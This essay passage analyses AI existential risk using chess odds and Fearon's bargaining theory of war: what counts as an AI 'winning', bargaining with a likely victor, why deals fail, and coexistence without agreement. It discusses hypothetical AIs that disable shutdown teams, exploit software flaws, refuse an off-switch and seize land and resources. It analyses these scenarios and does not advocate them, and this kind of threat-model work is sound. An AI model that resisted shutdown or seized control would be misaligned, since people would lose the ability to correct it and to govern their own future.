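Grace's last objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power, and can do things no individual could, yet few people expect them to exterminate humanity. Defenders of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people and are less intelligent than a superintelligence would be. Grace says the argument then needs to include these differences. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that such a catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

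A defender of the analogy might reply that only one AI has to have a dangerous goal. If each of a hundred AIs had an independent 2% chance of having one, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. But AIs with similar training might well share their goals, so the risks would be far from independent. If their goals differed, the one with the dangerous goal might have to defeat the others as well as humanity.

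### What counts as winning

Chess has only three results, so "Stockfish will win" has a clear meaning. A conflict with an AI could end in many more ways. The probabilities below are invented, and the first four outcomes are assumed to come after open fighting.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% |
| People survive but lose control of their future | 15% |
| Partial loss: the AI keeps some territory or resources | 15% |
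| Stalemate | 10% |
| Settlement without open fighting | 20% |
| No open conflict, and people stay in control | 35% |

Someone with exactly these beliefs could put the chance that "the AI wins" at 5% if they count only extinction, or at 35% if they count every loss of control or resources. If asked who would win a fight, they would leave out the last two rows, and their answer could range from 11% to 78%. Two people who give different figures may therefore disagree only about what "wins" means.

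A forecast about fighting also misses the ways humanity could lose control without a fight. Grace distinguishes rapid destruction from a gradual process in which AI systems accumulate power and resources until they control the future. She adds that control is a vague idea and isn't zero-sum. A new medicine, for example, can give everyone more control over a disease. A war could also leave both sides worse off by wrecking power stations and data centres, whereas chess players can't both lose.

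In chess, both sides normally win the same way, by checkmating the other's king. But in an Armageddon game, which tournaments sometimes use to break ties, White gets more time and a draw counts as a win for Black. Suppose two grandmasters would each normally win 20% of their games and draw 60%. Ignoring White's extra time, Black's chance of winning would rise from 20% to 80%, although neither player had improved. Based on his rating, Carlsen could expect 18 draws and no wins in a thousand games against Stockfish. Even he would win 1.8% of the time if draws counted as wins for him.

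One side in a conflict with an AI might also have a much harder task than the other. If the AI only had to survive and spread, people would have to stop every copy. If the AI had to disable everyone who could stop it, people would need only one countermeasure that worked. Suppose fifty independent teams could each shut the AI down, and it had a 98% chance of disabling any one of them in time. Its chance of disabling them all would be only about 36%.

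The AI's goal determines which of these tasks it faces. Surviving on a few rented computers might be fairly easy, but an AI that wanted most of the world's energy would also have to take and hold the power stations. It is probably also much easier for some people to survive in remote places than for humanity to keep control of its governments and industries. Someone could therefore think extinction unlikely and still expect humanity to lose control.

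### Bargaining with a likely winner

Chess players share one point between them whatever happens, so they can't both do better by avoiding the game. A war is different because it destroys things both sides want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two people who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole amount with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

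The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger. Let the whole prize be worth 1, let p be the AI's chance of winning and let c be what fighting would cost it, measured in the same units. The AI expects p − c from a war, so it should accept any deal that gives it more than that. The most humanity can keep is the rest:

1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c

Suppose everything at stake is worth 1, the AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.15 by fighting. The AI then expects 0.75 from a war. People expect 0.1 − 0.15, or −0.05, so they would rather hand over everything than fight. Any deal that left people with less than 0.25 would be better than war for both sides.

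| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | AI's expected gain from war | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* notes that some deal is better for both sides than fighting, whatever their chances of winning, as long as war harms them both. But an AI that drove a hard bargain could leave people with nothing, because fighting would leave them even worse off. Confidence that an AI would win a war is therefore also a reason to worry about the terms of peace.

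The AI's goal also affects which deals it would accept. Fearon assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. An AI that saw no value in anything short of total control would violate this assumption, and it would reject a 75% share and fight. An AI that could get 95% of what it wanted from a tenth of the world's resources should prefer that tenth to a war worth 75% on average, and people could keep the other nine tenths.

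### Why deals fail

Fearon's main question is why wars happen if there is always a deal that both sides would prefer. One answer is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9, but people put theirs at 0.6. If each side expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 0.15 of what is at stake, the AI wants a share of at least 0.75 and people want at least 0.45. These add up to 1.2, so no division satisfies both.

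Two sides that disagree about who would win a war could share what they know, but each has reasons to bluff or keep secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chance at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

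An AI with a winning plan would have the same problem. If it told people which software flaw it meant to exploit, they could fix the flaw. But without that evidence that the AI could win, they might refuse terms they would have accepted if they had expected to lose. So Yudkowsky's claim that people could not foresee how a superintelligence would win is also a reason to expect negotiations to fail.

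The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He expects the two sides to disagree about their chances of winning more than human enemies usually do. One reason is that nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. He also expects many people to assume that AI systems could never be more than obedient tools, which amounts to putting humanity's chance of winning at 100%.

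A small group that expects to lose a war might still fight to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Fearon gives the examples of Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. People might likewise resist one AI in the hope of discouraging others.

Another obstacle is that no court could make either side keep its promises. This matters most when the balance of power is changing. Suppose an AI and humanity have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The AI would win a war with probability 0.2 now and 0.9 next year. War costs each side 0.15, and the winner of a war this year takes both prizes. People can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.15, or 1.45, from attacking now. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most all of this year's prize, and next year it will give up no more than 0.25. People would then get at most 1.25, so they do better to attack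 now.

Both sides would have preferred a deal giving people three quarters of each prize to a war. People would get 1.5 and the AI 0.5, compared with the 0.25 the AI expects from a war now. But by next year the AI would be strong enough to demand more, and both sides know this in advance. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack. He adds that a rising power can sometimes prevent this by limiting its own strength. Goldstein therefore suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities, although an AI might see such a cap as a defeat.

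An advantage from striking first can also make peace unstable. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.9 if it attacked first but only 0.5 if people did. With the same costs, the AI would need at least 0.75 of the prize to keep the peace and people would need at least 0.35, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace. He says leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, and he thinks such advantages mostly make wars with other causes more likely.

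Some disputes are also over things that are hard to divide. Fearon gives the example of which prince should take the Spanish throne. An off-switch for an AI is similar, since it either works or doesn't. The two sides could in principle draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts, but the loser would have to accept the result. This fits Powell's (2006) argument that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Goldstein says an off-switch is especially hard to bargain over because agreeing to one would weaken the AI.

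Better ways of making promises would help. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, though it is about AIs bargaining with each other. People would need a way to check that an AI's commitment was actually binding.

Goldstein also considers whether the two sides could keep a war limited. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can rely on familiar limits, such as sparing each other's cities, but an AI might have no cities or civilians to spare, and its data centres might be inside human cities. One remedy, adapted from a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish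 a list that matches each human city with a particular computing cluster, so that each side knows what it would lose by attacking.

These obstacles make war possible, but they aren't enough to predict when it will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. So someone might be certain that the AI would win 90% of wars and still have little idea whether there would be one. If they put the chance of war at 20%, the chance that the AI would fight and win one would be 18%.

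### Peace without an agreement

Agents with conflicting goals often live alongside each other without negotiating. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone, apparently because they catch more rodents near the monkeys. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers usually move away. People ignore most plankton. Some writers infer that even an AI with very different goals would be more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them than to destroy them. They add that greater ability would make all of these options easier, so it doesn't by itself make extermination more likely.

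A common reply is that this kind of peace depends on the two sides having comparable power. Goldstein limits his model to AIs with roughly human-level power for this reason. People who step on an ant-hill don't bargain with the ants first, because the ants can't do them serious harm. Trade may not protect the weaker side either. Suppose a farmer's labour is worth 5 to an AI, but the farmer's land would be worth 100 as a site for solar panels. The AI gains by trading if it has to respect the farmer's ownership, but it gains much more by taking the land if it can do so at a cost of 10.

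The strong sometimes spare the weak, so the reply is overstated if it means that they never do. Bees could not win a war against humanity, but people protect them because pollination would be expensive to replace. If an AI spared humanity for the same reason, people would be safe only while they were useful to it, and a more capable AI could probably replace them more easily.

A stronger party can be indifferent to a weaker one and still destroy it. People who clear a rainforest seldom have anything against the animals in it. Most of the species that people leave alone, such as plankton, live in places or ways that don't interfere with human plans. Wolves and bears have fared much worse on land that farmers wanted. If defenders are right that most goals call for more resources, an AI would have a use for the land and energy that people live on, and it would treat humanity more as farmers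 treated wolves than as people treat the species they leave alone.
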